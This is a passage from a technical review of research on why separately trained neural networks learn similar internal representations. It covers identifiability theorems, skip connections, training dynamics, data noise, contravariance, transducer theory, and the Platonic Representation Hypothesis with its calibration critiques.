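Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to test, but they argue that common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances, and they check the assumption's consequences in experiments. In one, they trained pairs of autoencoders on handwritten digits, using linear layers that preserve distances and leaky ReLUs that multiply negative numbers by $\alpha$. With three layers in the decoder, the part that reconstructs the image, distances can change by at most a factor of $1/\alpha^3$, which is 8 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 1.37 for $\alpha=0.9$. As predicted, the closer the decoder came to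 preserving distances, the better a rigid motion matched the two compressed layers. A feature of the architecture controlled the similarity here, while the objective stayed the same.

They also compared pairs of existing models with the same architecture, loss and training data. The table gives the average error that remains after applying the best map of each kind, as a fraction of the representation's diameter.

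| Pair of models | Reordering | Rigid motion and scaling | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

For the Pythia language models, this tests the linear theorem but not the extension to earlier layers. The remaining errors are hard to judge without a baseline such as shuffled inputs, because typical distances between points may be much smaller than the full diameter. Unrestricted linear maps did only a little better than rigid motions, which is more informative than the errors themselves. The linear theorem permits any amount of stretching between two runs, but these runs seem to differ by only a little stretching, and equal output distributions can't explain why.

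### Recovering the factors behind the data

The results so far concern whether different networks learn similar representations, which Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability. They distinguish it from structural identifiability, in which a network recovers the hidden factors that generated the data, such as the position and colour of an object. Two networks that both recover these factors must have similar representations, but similarity doesn't guarantee recovery, because both networks could mix the factors in a way that can't be undone.

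Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) show in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that a network trained with an ordinary classification loss can recover the hidden factors behind its data, up to a linear map. They treat the world as the second model in the identifiability theorem. They assume that each input comes from a list of hidden factors $z$ on a unit sphere, and that the true class probabilities are a softmax over the dot products of $z$ with class vectors. A network that matches these probabilities exactly must then have an embedding that is an invertible linear function of $z$. If the embeddings also have length 1, the linear map must preserve lengths, so it can only rotate or reflect the factors.

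The conclusion depends on classes and factors being related in this way, which is difficult to check because nobody observes the factors. It also depends on matching the probabilities exactly. Nielsen and colleagues point out that their KL result applies here too, so a nearly minimal loss may not be enough to recover the factors. Nelson and colleagues say that, on real images, Reizinger and colleagues showed that linear classifiers could read off known concepts, but did not clearly show that the network had separated the factors from one another.

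Nelson and colleagues' structural theorem assumes that the factors are statistically independent and not normally distributed, that the process turning them into data nearly preserves distances, and that an autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly. A white square sliding across a black image satisfies the distance condition, because equal movements change equal numbers of pixels. Under these assumptions, independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for axes whose values are statistically independent, approximately recovers the factors up to their order and sign.

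The researchers tested how well each axis isolates one factor, using four image datasets with known factors. Adding ICA to a plain autoencoder raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65, while the best specialized method scored 0.59. On the only dataset of real photographs, which show a robot arm, ICA scored 0.44 and a specialized method scored 0.51. For every method, the researchers used the known factors to choose the best model, which wouldn't be possible in most applications.

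Scores of this kind can be misleading. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) reports that every metric it examined for comparing learned representations with true factors fails in at least one common setting. For example, when the true factors are correlated, the widely used mean correlation coefficient can reach 0.97 for a representation that hasn't identified them.

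## The view that architecture, data and learning dynamics produce the similarity

The identifiability theorems don't explain why trained networks seem to differ by only a little stretching, or why their lower layers often match too. Both may result from how people build and train networks.

### Layers that pass on what they receive

Many architectures contain skip connections, another name for the residual connections described earlier. A block with a skip connection receives activations $h_l$, computes a change $f(h_l)$ and passes on the sum:

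$$h_{l+1}=h_l+f(h_l)$$

If each block makes only a small change to its input, neighbouring layers are similar whatever the network has learned. If each change is also uncorrelated with all earlier activations and its variance is spread over the same directions in the same proportions as theirs, the CKA between two layers is the earlier layer's total variance divided by the later layer's. For example, if the first layer has a variance of 9 and each block adds 1, the first two layers have a CKA of 0.9, and the first and tenth have a CKA of 0.5. CKA is therefore higher between closer layers, even if the changes are random.

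Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, found this pattern in vision transformers. They could take the cosine between one input's activations at two layers because all layers of a transformer have the same width. A rotation changes this cosine but not CKA. The two measures followed the same trend, so there seems to be little rotation between layers. In nine-layer fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the trends agreed only when the networks had skip connections.

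Jiang and colleagues prove that if each input's activations move in a straight line from the first layer to the last, the cosine similarity between two layers' activations rises as the layers get closer. They argue that weight decay pushes networks towards such straight paths. But in the example with random changes, the cosine similarity also rises as layers get closer, even though the paths aren't straight, so this pattern is weak evidence for straight paths.

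Removing skip connections gives more direct evidence of their effect. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) trained vision transformers with no skip connections in one chosen block. The layers before that block had very little similarity to the layers after it, though performance fell by only 4 per cent when the block was in the middle of the network. Similarity also depends on where in a block the activations are read. In a 50-layer residual network, *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) found high similarity between neighbouring layers read after the skip connection is added, while layers inside the blocks mostly resembled only themselves.

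Similarity also depends on how a shortcut rejoins the network. *All are Worth Words* (2022) studied an image-generating transformer with and without extra, longer shortcuts from early blocks to late ones. Neighbouring blocks were similar if the network had no long shortcuts or added the shortcut's activations to the main ones. The similarity was low if the network concatenated the two sets of activations and mixed them with a learned linear map.

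Skip connections aren't the only cause of similar layers. Kornblith and colleagues found that more than half of the layers in a plain convolutional network with eight times the usual depth were very similar to the last one. Nguyen and colleagues traced long runs of similar layers to a few images with very large activations.

### A network as a path

In *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations*, Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2023) treat each layer as a point in a space of representations. The distance between two layers is the angle whose cosine is their CKA, so a CKA of 1 gives 0 degrees and a CKA of 0.78 gives about 39 degrees. Unlike CKA, this distance satisfies the triangle inequality. A network is then a path from the images towards the labels, with one step per block.

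Lange and colleagues measured these paths in residual networks of various widths and depths and in VGG networks, using five seeds for each design. Deeper networks took smaller steps. Training generally lengthened the steps, so it made neighbouring layers less alike. The paths turned by roughly a right angle at most blocks. In wide, shallow networks, training made the turns sharper, although the researchers had expected it to straighten the paths.

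When paths from networks of different designs were plotted together, all the networks trained on CIFAR-10 followed nearly the same path. Networks trained on TinyImageNet, another set of labelled photographs, followed it at first but then diverged, even though all the networks were processing the same CIFAR-10 images. This suggests that training data affect the later part of the path more than design does, at least among convolutional networks. However, the plots are two-dimensional projections, which can hide differences.

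Skip connections can carry a match in early layers through to later ones, though they don't alone explain why different networks' representations follow similar routes from layer to layer. *Uncovering the Representation of Spiking Neural Networks Trained with Surrogate Gradient* (2023) compared ordinary residual networks with spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses. CKA between the two kinds of network fell after each convolution and rose back to nearly 1 each time a skip connection rejoined the main branch. The same mechanism might explain why some language models in the first section had higher CKA in their middle layers before training than after. Untrained blocks may change the activations so little that those layers still mostly represent the input both models share.

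### Why small starting weights matter

Gradient descent can also lead networks with different starting weights to similar hidden layers. This can happen in two-layer linear networks, which turn an input $x$ into $W_2W_1x$. As described earlier, many different hidden layers can produce the same function in these networks, because the second layer can undo any invertible change $M$ to the hidden layer.

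If training minimises the squared error in very small steps, the weights change at rates proportional to

$$\frac{dW_1}{dt}=W_2^\top E,\qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt}=E\,W_1^\top$$

where $E$ is the part of the error that a better linear map could still remove. It follows that $W_1W_1^\top$ and $W_2^\top W_2$ always change by the same amount, so their difference keeps its starting value. If the weights start near zero, this difference stays near zero and the two layers remain balanced. The only changes $M$ that preserve the balance are rotations and reflections of the directions that the network uses. CKA ignores these, so two such networks that learn the same function have a CKA of 1 in their hidden layers.

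Similarly, for each ReLU unit, the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights stays constant. For the first hidden unit in the earlier example, this difference is −8 in network A and 8 in network B, so neither unit could have grown from weights near zero. Like weight decay, small starting weights can therefore remove these differences in scale.

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli that all deep linear networks that solve a task optimally with the smallest possible weights have the same representational geometry. Linear networks with larger weights can compute the same function with different representations.

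*Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) also derives similarity from training, but argues that training is irreversible and so erases information about the starting weights. In one experiment, two six-layer networks trained independently on randomly transformed MNIST images became perfectly aligned for every pair of layers. According to one of the paper's theorems, weight decay prevents such universal representations, whereas in the proof by Saxe and colleagues small weights produce them. The results rest on different assumptions and need not conflict, but together they rule out any simple claim that weight decay makes networks more alike.

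### A theory of two inputs

*When Representations Align* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2024) tries to extend this kind of analysis to nonlinear networks of any design. It divides a network at a hidden layer into an encoder, which turns inputs into activations, and a decoder, which turns activations into outputs. It then follows just two inputs through training.

They assume that the encoder and decoder are smooth functions, so each is nearly linear between the two inputs if the inputs have similar activations. They also assume that the network is flexible enough for gradient descent to adjust these local linear maps directly. The architecture then matters only through the speeds at which the encoder and decoder learn, which they estimate from training runs.

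Let $d_x$ be the distance between the two inputs, $d_y$ the distance between their targets and $d_h$ the distance between their hidden activations after training. For small starting weights, the theory gives

$$d_h^2=c\,d_x\,d_y$$

where $c$ depends on the two learning speeds. This is the same balance as in the linear network. If both parts learn equally fast, $c$ is 1 and both stretch or shrink distances by the same factor. Inputs that are 4 apart with targets 1 apart end up with activations 2 apart, since each part halves the distance. Inputs with the same target merge.

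If all pairs of inputs followed this rule with the same $c$, the value of $c$ would not affect CKA. Two networks of different designs would then have a CKA of 1, because the inputs and targets alone would determine the relative distances.

With large starting weights, the activations start far apart, and the decoder can fit each target without moving them. The final distances then depend on the inputs and the random weights. Such networks could still have similar representations, because wide random layers tend to distort the distances between inputs in much the same way, but this similarity would not come from learning.

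Van Rossem and Saxe tested the theory on a 20-layer network with 500 units per layer and on variants with different connections and activation functions. After they fitted two constants for each network, the theory closely matched three curves recorded during training on two inputs. In a harder test, they fitted the constants for one combination of input and target distances and used them to predict the final hidden distance for others.

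Another test used the XOR task, which has four inputs and two possible targets. In the 20-layer network with small starting weights, the representations of inputs with the same target merged, as predicted. In a two-layer network, this happened for only one of the two same-target pairs, probably because the network was not flexible enough.

They trained a four-layer network on MNIST 50 times and averaged, across runs, the distances between its activations for 100 images. These averages correlated at 0.70 with the distances the theory predicts, or at 0.51 without pairs of images of the same digit. Averaging over runs removes differences between seeds, so this tests the typical geometry more than the similarity of individual networks.

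The formula can't hold exactly for a whole dataset. If two images of a 3 merge, they must be equally far from any 7, but the formula gives them different distances if one looks more like the 7. The researchers had to adjust the MNIST distances to reduce such conflicts, and they see no clear way to extend the theory to larger datasets. In the 20-layer network, the theory was accurate only in the second half of the layers, so it doesn't explain why early layers match so well across networks.

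### Noise and the amount of data

Separately trained networks often see different samples of data as well as starting from different weights. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, calculate how much this matters in a simple case. A linear "teacher" produces the targets:

$$y=w^*\!\cdot x+\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is a random input with $d$ dimensions, $w^*$ is the teacher's fixed vector of random weights and $\epsilon$ is noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of these weights divided by the variance of the noise. Two students, both two-layer linear networks of the same design, learn from separate datasets of $n$ examples from this teacher.

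There is only one output and the weights start small, so balance forces the hidden layer to carry a single number for each input, however many units it has. Comparing the students' hidden layers therefore comes down to one correlation, $\rho$. With $\alpha=n/d$ for the number of samples per input dimension, Umar and Laio find that for large $n$ and $d$

$$\rho=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}} & \text{if }\alpha>1\\[3ex]\dfrac{\alpha\,\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} & \text{if }\alpha<1\end{cases}$$

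Each student learns the same teacher's weights plus an independent error from the noise in its own data. When $\alpha$ is above 1, $\rho$ is therefore the share of the learned weights' variance that comes from the teacher. The errors are largest in directions where the inputs hardly vary, because a little noise there can produce a large weight. These directions cause the largest errors when there are as many samples as dimensions, and $\rho$ then drops to 0.

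With fewer samples than dimensions, each student can learn only along the directions that its own inputs span. Two random sets of such directions overlap by a fraction $\alpha$, which explains the extra factor in the second line.

The proof assumes that the inputs in both datasets vary along the same directions. Independent datasets don't exactly satisfy this, but a direct calculation for them gives the same formula. If the students shared their directions, the factor $\alpha$ would disappear. With half as many samples as dimensions and an SNR of 1, the correlation would then be 0.33 instead of 0.17.

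The table shows what the formula gives for two levels of noise. Because each hidden layer carries one number, linear CKA is $\rho^2$.

| Samples per input dimension | $\rho$, SNR 1 | CKA, SNR 1 | $\rho$, SNR 5 | CKA, SNR 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 11 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Even without noise, the correlation is only $\alpha$ when there are fewer samples than dimensions, so a shortage of data is enough to keep the students from matching.

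Umar and Laio tested the theory in simulations with 200 input dimensions and 100 hidden units, and the results agreed with it. They measured similarity by how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts which inputs are close in the other, rather than by CKA.

They then put a ReLU in the students' hidden layer and repeated the simulations. Similarity still rose with the SNR and still had a sharp minimum, now where the number of samples was close to the number of weights. This is roughly where a network first becomes able to fit its training data perfectly. But the similarity no longer fell to zero there, so the formula's exact values don't apply to these networks.

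In the CIFAR-10 experiments, pairs of convolutional networks were trained on separate halves of the training set, or on smaller samples from them, with some labels replaced by random ones. More label noise made the last hidden layers less similar, and similarity was again lowest near the point of perfect fit. A fully connected network on MNIST behaved similarly. These results show that the quality and amount of data affect similarity in real classifiers. But both networks in each pair started from the same weights, so the experiments don't show how different seeds would change the result.

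### Similar networks that are not better networks

Umar and Laio also found that greater similarity doesn't always mean better generalization, which they measured by the error on new data. In the linear case with more samples than dimensions, students with different SNRs had the same error but different degrees of similarity. With very few samples, a higher SNR made students more similar and increased their error.

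Part of this depends on how we measure error. Their comparison varies the signal strength and keeps the noise fixed, so a higher SNR means larger targets and allows larger errors. If we divide the error by the signal's variance, a higher SNR lowers the error and raises the similarity at any sample size other than $\alpha=1$.

Comparing students at a fixed SNR avoids this problem. If the signal and the noise both have a variance of 1, students with almost no data have an error of about 2 and a correlation near 0. With half as many samples as dimensions, the correlation rises to 0.17 and the error rises to 2.5. The students become more alike because they have begun to learn from the teacher, but less accurate because they also fit a lot of noise.

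The CIFAR-10 results are less clear evidence that generalization and similarity are separate, because label noise both raised the peak in test error and reduced similarity. Good generalization and similar representations can therefore occur together, but one does not guarantee the other.

### How much the design matters

In the theory of two inputs, architecture affects only the learning speeds, as long as the network is flexible enough. Experiments show larger effects. Raghu and colleagues compared vision transformers with residual convolutional networks and found that similar layers were at different relative depths. The lower half of the convolutional network resembled about the lowest quarter of the transformer, and the upper half resembled roughly the next third of the transformer. The transformer's highest layers were less similar to all parts of the convolutional network.

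They traced some of the difference to attention. A convolution combines nearby parts of an image, whereas attention can also combine distant ones. When they kept only some of the attention heads in the transformer's first block, the heads that combined nearby parts were the most similar to the convolutional network's lower layers. CKA fell steadily as the heads combined more distant parts.

Data also affected this difference. Large transformers trained on a very large image collection learned to attend locally with some heads in their lower layers, but those trained only on ImageNet did not and performed much worse. With enough data, a transformer can apparently learn part of what is built into a convolutional network.

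The architecture and training method can also affect how a layer's representations change during training. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) trained image classifiers for up to 4,000 epochs and used CKA to compare each layer with itself at different times. The layers changed together in vision transformers but at different times in residual networks. The transitions were sharper with SGD than with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

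Sharon and Dar found that when a residual network was trained with Adam, its first layer eventually became more similar to its random initialization than to its state when the network generalized best. This didn't happen with SGD. Two networks with the same architecture and data could therefore have different first layers if they were trained with different optimizers or for different lengths of time. But Sharon and Dar mostly followed single networks over time, so their results don't show how large this effect is between separately trained networks.

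The strongest evidence that design matters comes from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry their activations forward. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 of them on each of three tasks from neuroscience. They varied the architecture, activation function, number of units and strength of weight decay, with 30 seeds for each combination. Nearly all the networks learned their tasks well.

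The networks clustered by architecture and activation function when compared using SVCCA, and CKA gave similar results. On a task of adding up one noisy signal while ignoring another, untrained ReLU networks were on average closer to trained ReLU networks than to trained networks with a different activation function, so design affected the geometry more than learning did.

They found much more agreement in the networks' fixed points, which are patterns of activation that stay the same from one step to the next. In one task, the networks had to remember three values, each either 1 or −1. A representative network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of values, and unstable points between them that directed the activations to the right one. The connections between these points varied little with the architecture. In the adding task, however, the arrangement of fixed points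 depended on the activation function.

These results are hard to reconcile with a theory in which architecture affects representations only by changing learning speeds. The recurrent networks may be too constrained, or their initial weights too large, for the theory to apply. Either way, we can't assume that successful networks will have the same geometry just because they learned the same task by gradient descent.

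### Models trained on different data

These accounts cover parts of the problem but leave out large nonlinear models trained on different data. Skip connections explain why a transformer's activations change gradually with depth, but not why models from different companies go through similar arrangements of texts in a similar order from layer to layer. The exact results about learning concern linear networks or pairs of inputs. Umar and Laio used two datasets with different examples from the same source, and left networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, to future work.

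Their formula also suggests how similar two students become when they learn from different teachers. If the teachers' weights have a correlation of $r$, the students' errors are still independent, so the formula is multiplied by $r$. As the amount of training data grows, the correlation between the students approaches $r$ but never exceeds it. In this simple case, networks trained on different data become similar only to the extent that the data contain the same regularities.

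## The view that networks converge on the structure of the task or the world

Images and text are very different data, but they could contain the same regularities if both describe the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are converging in their representations on "a shared statistical model of reality". The hypothesis concerns a trend, so weak similarity between today's models doesn't refute it, but it would count against the hypothesis if similarity stopped rising as models became more capable.

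Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, summarizes three pressures towards convergence that Huh and colleagues propose. First, training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. Second, larger models can express more functions, so two architectures are more likely to have a good solution in common. Third, gradient descent is biased towards simple solutions.

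Capacity alone can't produce convergence. A larger model can express more solutions, both ones it shares with another model and ones it doesn't. Something else, such as the bias towards simplicity, has to make both models choose a shared solution. All three pressures could also make networks alike when they learn the same task from the same data. The distinctive claim of the hypothesis is that image models and text models should become alike too.

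The main evidence therefore compares vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia, each paired with a text. The vision model receives the images and the language model the texts, so row $i$ of both representations belongs to the same pair. The mutual nearest-neighbour score works like Wolfram and Schein's measure and gives the average share of nearest neighbours that the two representations have in common.

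For example, if four of the ten images closest to a photograph of a lighthouse are paired with four of the ten texts closest to the photograph's own text, the item scores 0.4. Two unrelated representations would average $10/1023$, or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that the score between vision and language models rises as the language models get better.

### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

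Cao and Yamins (2024) make a related argument that requires only one task. They propose that, for networks of a fixed size, the solutions to a hard task differ less from each other than the solutions to an easy one. They call this the contravariance principle, because the variety of solutions falls as the constraints get stronger. For example, a network that only has to tell cats from cars can encode a cat's breed in any way, or not at all, but a network that also has to name the breed has fewer options.

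*Contravariance Theory*, by Yamins and Nayebi, defines difficulty mathematically, which Cao and Yamins didn't do. The definition counts the units a task requires. A ReLU unit is "used" if its input is negative for some data and positive for other data, and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. The difficulty $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of used units in layer $\ell$ with which a network of the given architecture can reduce its loss to $\varepsilon$.

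The paper's first theorem compares two networks A and B just before their ReLUs. Suppose that an affine map turns A's values into B's at layer $\ell$, and another affine map does so at layer $\ell+1$. Then every used unit of A at layer $\ell$ must match a unit of B, up to rescaling. If A has $d_\ell$ units in that layer and solves the task to a loss of at most $\varepsilon$, the share of matched units is at least

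$$\frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell}$$

So if a layer has 100 units and the task requires 60 of them, at least 60 per cent match.

The proof relies on the kink that each ReLU produces where its input crosses zero. Suppose A's units receive $z_1$ and $z_2$, while B's receive the rotated values $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$, so an affine map relates the two layers before the ReLU. At the next layer, A's values have kinks where $z_1=0$ or $z_2=0$, and B's have kinks where $z_1=-z_2$ or $z_1=z_2$. An invertible affine map can't remove a kink or move it to other inputs, so no such map relates the two networks at the next layer.

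Godfrey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by considering every possible activation. Here the kinks only have to appear in the data, but enough of them must appear there. If the activations lay along a curve, they might cross the boundary $z_1=0$ at only one point, and many different units have a boundary through that point.

This theorem assumes that the networks already match up to affine maps, so it doesn't explain why they match. A second theorem assumes an affine match only at the last compared layer and shows that the units also match at every earlier layer, which the paper calls "zippering". The identifiability theorem could establish that match at the last layer, and the two results together would cover the lower layers as well.

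The zippering theorem requires each layer to be minimal, roughly meaning that it has no redundant units. It also allows exceptions, but they make up a set of weights with zero measure. Minimality has to exclude more than idle units, as a small example shows. Let the input $x$ lie between −1 and 3, and let the first hidden layer contain $u=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $r=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$. The output is

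$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u-1+ar)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2u-1+(1-a)r)$$

for some $a$ between 0 and 1. The unit $r$ is active only when $x$ is above 2, and both second-layer units are positive there, so $a$ cancels out of the sum. Networks with $a=0.2$ and $a=0.8$ compute the same function, but no reordering and rescaling matches their second layers. Deleting any of the hidden units would change the output. The example also survives small changes to the weights, so it doesn't have zero measure. The definition of minimality must therefore rule it out, and we don't know how many trained networks would meet such a definition.

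A further problem is that the approximate version of the theorem multiplies the squared error at the last layer by a constant for each layer below. If the error could double at each of ten layers, the squared error could quadruple at each, and the combined factor would be about a million. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated the constants for real architectures.

Yamins and Nayebi support the theory with earlier measurements by Thobani and colleagues on convolutional image classifiers similar to AlexNet, trained from different random seeds. The networks' activations were close to a linear match before each ReLU, matched less well after it, and matched closely again before the next one. Yamins and Nayebi take the weaker match after each ReLU as a sign that the networks use their ReLUs. But if the units matched one to one up to positive rescaling, the layers would match equally well before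 and after the ReLU. The weaker match suggests that many units in these networks don't have close counterparts in the others.

The theorem also doesn't explain the effect of width. For a fixed task, the guaranteed share $m_\ell/d_\ell$ shrinks as layers get wider, but in the experiments described earlier, wider networks usually matched better. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a lower bound. Yamins and Nayebi expect $m_\ell/d_\ell$ to be moderate or high in practice, partly because larger language models keep improving, and they suggest checking this by removing units or retraining narrower networks. In their merging experiments, Chen and colleagues removed far more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, which is at least consistent with harder tasks using more of the network.

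For transformers, the theory predicts matching units only in some components. The residual stream, which carries activations along the skip connections, should match only up to an affine map. The hidden units of the fully connected blocks and the attention heads should match individually, though the heads may differ by changes such as the one to queries and keys described earlier. A search for matching units in the residual stream could therefore fail even if the theory is correct.

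The most direct evidence for contravariance comes from varying the difficulty of the task. *Contravariance Theory* cites a study of recurrent networks by Huang and colleagues, in which harder tasks made the learned dynamics more similar across seeds, even as the weights became more different. The principle might also explain why the recurrent networks studied by Maheswaranathan and colleagues differed so much by architecture, since nearly all of them learned their tasks well and the tasks may therefore have been easy. But that explanation needs an independent measure of difficulty, because otherwise any difference between networks could count as proof that the task was easy.

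### Machines with the same behaviour

Cifuentes studies the same problem in abstract machines called transducers. At each step, a transducer receives an input, then produces an output and moves to a new hidden state according to fixed probabilities. Its interface is the probability it gives to each output sequence for each input sequence. Cifuentes asks whether two machines with the same interface, which behave identically from the outside, must also have something in common inside.

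One of Cifuentes's examples is a machine that alternates between outputting 0 and 1 while its input is "continue", and stays in its current state when the input is "stay". Two states are enough, but a machine with four states can do the same thing by going through two copies of the cycle. Merging the corresponding states turns the larger machine into the smaller one without changing its behaviour. If every machine with a given interface reduced to the same smallest machine in this way, they would all share its structure.

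This isn't always true for ordinary transducers. Earlier work showed that some interfaces have several smallest machines that don't reduce to one another. Cifuentes proves that for some simple interfaces, the machines remain far apart even when a small error is allowed. Identical behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee even approximately similar internal structure.

The result is different for linear transducers, where the smallest machine for a given interface is unique up to an invertible linear map. The state of a linear transducer is a vector, and each pair $\sigma$ of an input and an output acts on it as a matrix $M_\sigma$. One can construct the smallest machine from a table with a row for every possible history and a column for every possible continuation, where each entry is the probability of the whole sequence. The rank of the table is the number of dimensions the machine needs. In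 the example, every history that can occur leads to one of two predictions (0 next or 1 next), so the rank is 2.

A linear map $L$ reduces one linear transducer to another with matrices $N_\sigma$ if it preserves the starting state and the readout and satisfies

$$LM_\sigma=N_\sigma L$$

This is a naturality square whose horizontal arrows are steps in time instead of layers. Cifuentes also defines an approximate version, in which the two sides may differ slightly. He proves that if the table for an interface $I$ has finite rank, the smallest machines for all sufficiently similar interfaces reduce approximately to the smallest machine for $I$. If the interfaces differ by $\varepsilon$, the error is at most $\Gamma_I\varepsilon$, where $\Gamma_I$ depends only on $I$. Chen and colleagues' proposal has no similar result showing that nearly equal behaviour implies nearly commuting squares.

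A similar result holds for predictive transducers, whose states contain no information about the future beyond that in the past inputs and outputs. The smallest such transducer merges all histories that lead to the same predictions. It is also stable under small changes to the interface if its states are sufficiently distinguishable.

These theorems apply to a neural network only if its activations contain such a machine. Cifuentes cites experiments that partly support this for predictive transducers, but knows of none that looked for linear ones. The theorems also compare machines that receive the same inputs and produce nearly the same outputs. This could describe two language models but not an image model and a language model, so the results support convergence on a task more than convergence on the world.

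### Describing an item by its relations

In *The Indra Representation Hypothesis for Multimodal Alignment*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue more specifically that models of different modalities converge on a shared structure of relations between items. The name comes from Indra's net, a Buddhist image of a web of jewels in which each jewel reflects all the others. They represent each item by its distances to every item in the dataset instead of by its activations.

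They base this on the Yoneda lemma, a theorem of category theory which implies that an object's arrows to all other objects determine it up to isomorphism. In their category, the objects are the samples, and a single number $d(i,j)$, the distance from sample $i$ to sample $j$, replaces the set of arrows between them. Combining two arrows corresponds to adding two distances, and the rule for combining arrows becomes the triangle inequality. The lemma then implies that the lists of distances preserve the original distances. For a symmetric distance, this means

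$$d(i,j)=\max_k|d(i,k)-d(j,k)|$$

The triangle inequality ensures that no difference on the right exceeds $d(i,j)$, and the difference at $k=j$ equals $d(i,j)$. For example, suppose a dog is 20 degrees from a cat and 80 from a car, and the cat is 70 from the car. In the order dog, cat, car, the dog's list of distances is (0, 20, 80) and the cat's is (20, 0, 70). The largest difference between matching entries is 20, which is the distance from dog to cat.

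This use of category theory is correct, but it doesn't support the claim about convergence. The equation holds for any distances that satisfy the triangle inequality, including those in an untrained network. It concerns one network at a time and provides no translation between two networks, so there are no naturality squares to check. Whether two networks produce similar lists is still an empirical question, close to the one researchers already study when they compare tables with RSA and CKA.

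The theorem also doesn't cover every step of the method. Lu and colleagues measure distance by the angle between two embeddings, so items whose embeddings differ only in length get identical lists. In practice they may also set some entries to zero or rescale them, which can break the equation above.

They report that the lists make models of images, text and speech easier to match without further training. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* describes an earlier method that works on the same principle but records only the angles between an item and a set of shared reference examples. Such lists can help connect models even if the relations agree only well enough to find the right match.

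### Correcting for width and depth

The evidence for the Platonic hypothesis depends on similarity rising with capability, and more capable models are usually wider and deeper. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that width and depth can each raise a similarity score even when two models' representations have nothing in common.

Width raises CKA through the small-sample bias described earlier. Their comparisons used 1,024 inputs, and the ratio of units to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. At a ratio of 8, two unrelated layers of independent units would have a CKA of about 0.89. The bias is smaller in real layers but still tends to grow with width. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem because its chance level depends only on the numbers of neighbours and inputs.

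Depth can affect similarity scores because researchers often don't know which layers to compare. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. More layers give more chances of a high score. When Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated random layers, the highest CKA was larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

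Their correction, called calibration, repeats the whole analysis on shuffled data. It shuffles the texts relative to the images, using the same order for every layer of the language model, and again takes the highest score over all pairs of layers. After many repetitions, it sets a threshold $s_0$ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated version of a score $s$ is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0},\,0\right)$$

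If the raw score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, the calibrated score is 0.20. A perfect score stays at 1. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score would not be enough, because selecting the highest would still inflate the result.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to the original 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 pairs of models, from three families of language models and five of vision models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity correlates with the language model's capability. After calibration, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for the Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. They found the same pattern when they compared video and language models.

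They also tried a version of CKA that responds mainly to small distances, and it showed no alignment after calibration. The models therefore seem to place the same items near each other, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours, but the reverse need not hold.

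The correction is sound and removes most of the trend in CKA. But it doesn't show that the models lack a common global geometry, because a correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and the finding is more about how similarity changes with capability than about how much similarity there is. The sample of 1,024 pairs is also small for such wide models. With 100,000 pairs, the highest ratio of units to inputs would fall from 8 to about 0.08, and the bias would be small even without a correction.

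### Neighbours and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the calibration but disputes the conclusion. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. Because the measures differ in both respects, comparing them can't show which difference matters. The paper separates the two differences by testing local and global measures, each with and without distances.

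Their global measure without distances uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. The tree starts with the closest pair of items and grows by adding the next shortest link, skipping any link between items that are already connected. For 1,024 items, the tree has 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees, whatever their lengths. Two unrelated trees would share about two links on average.

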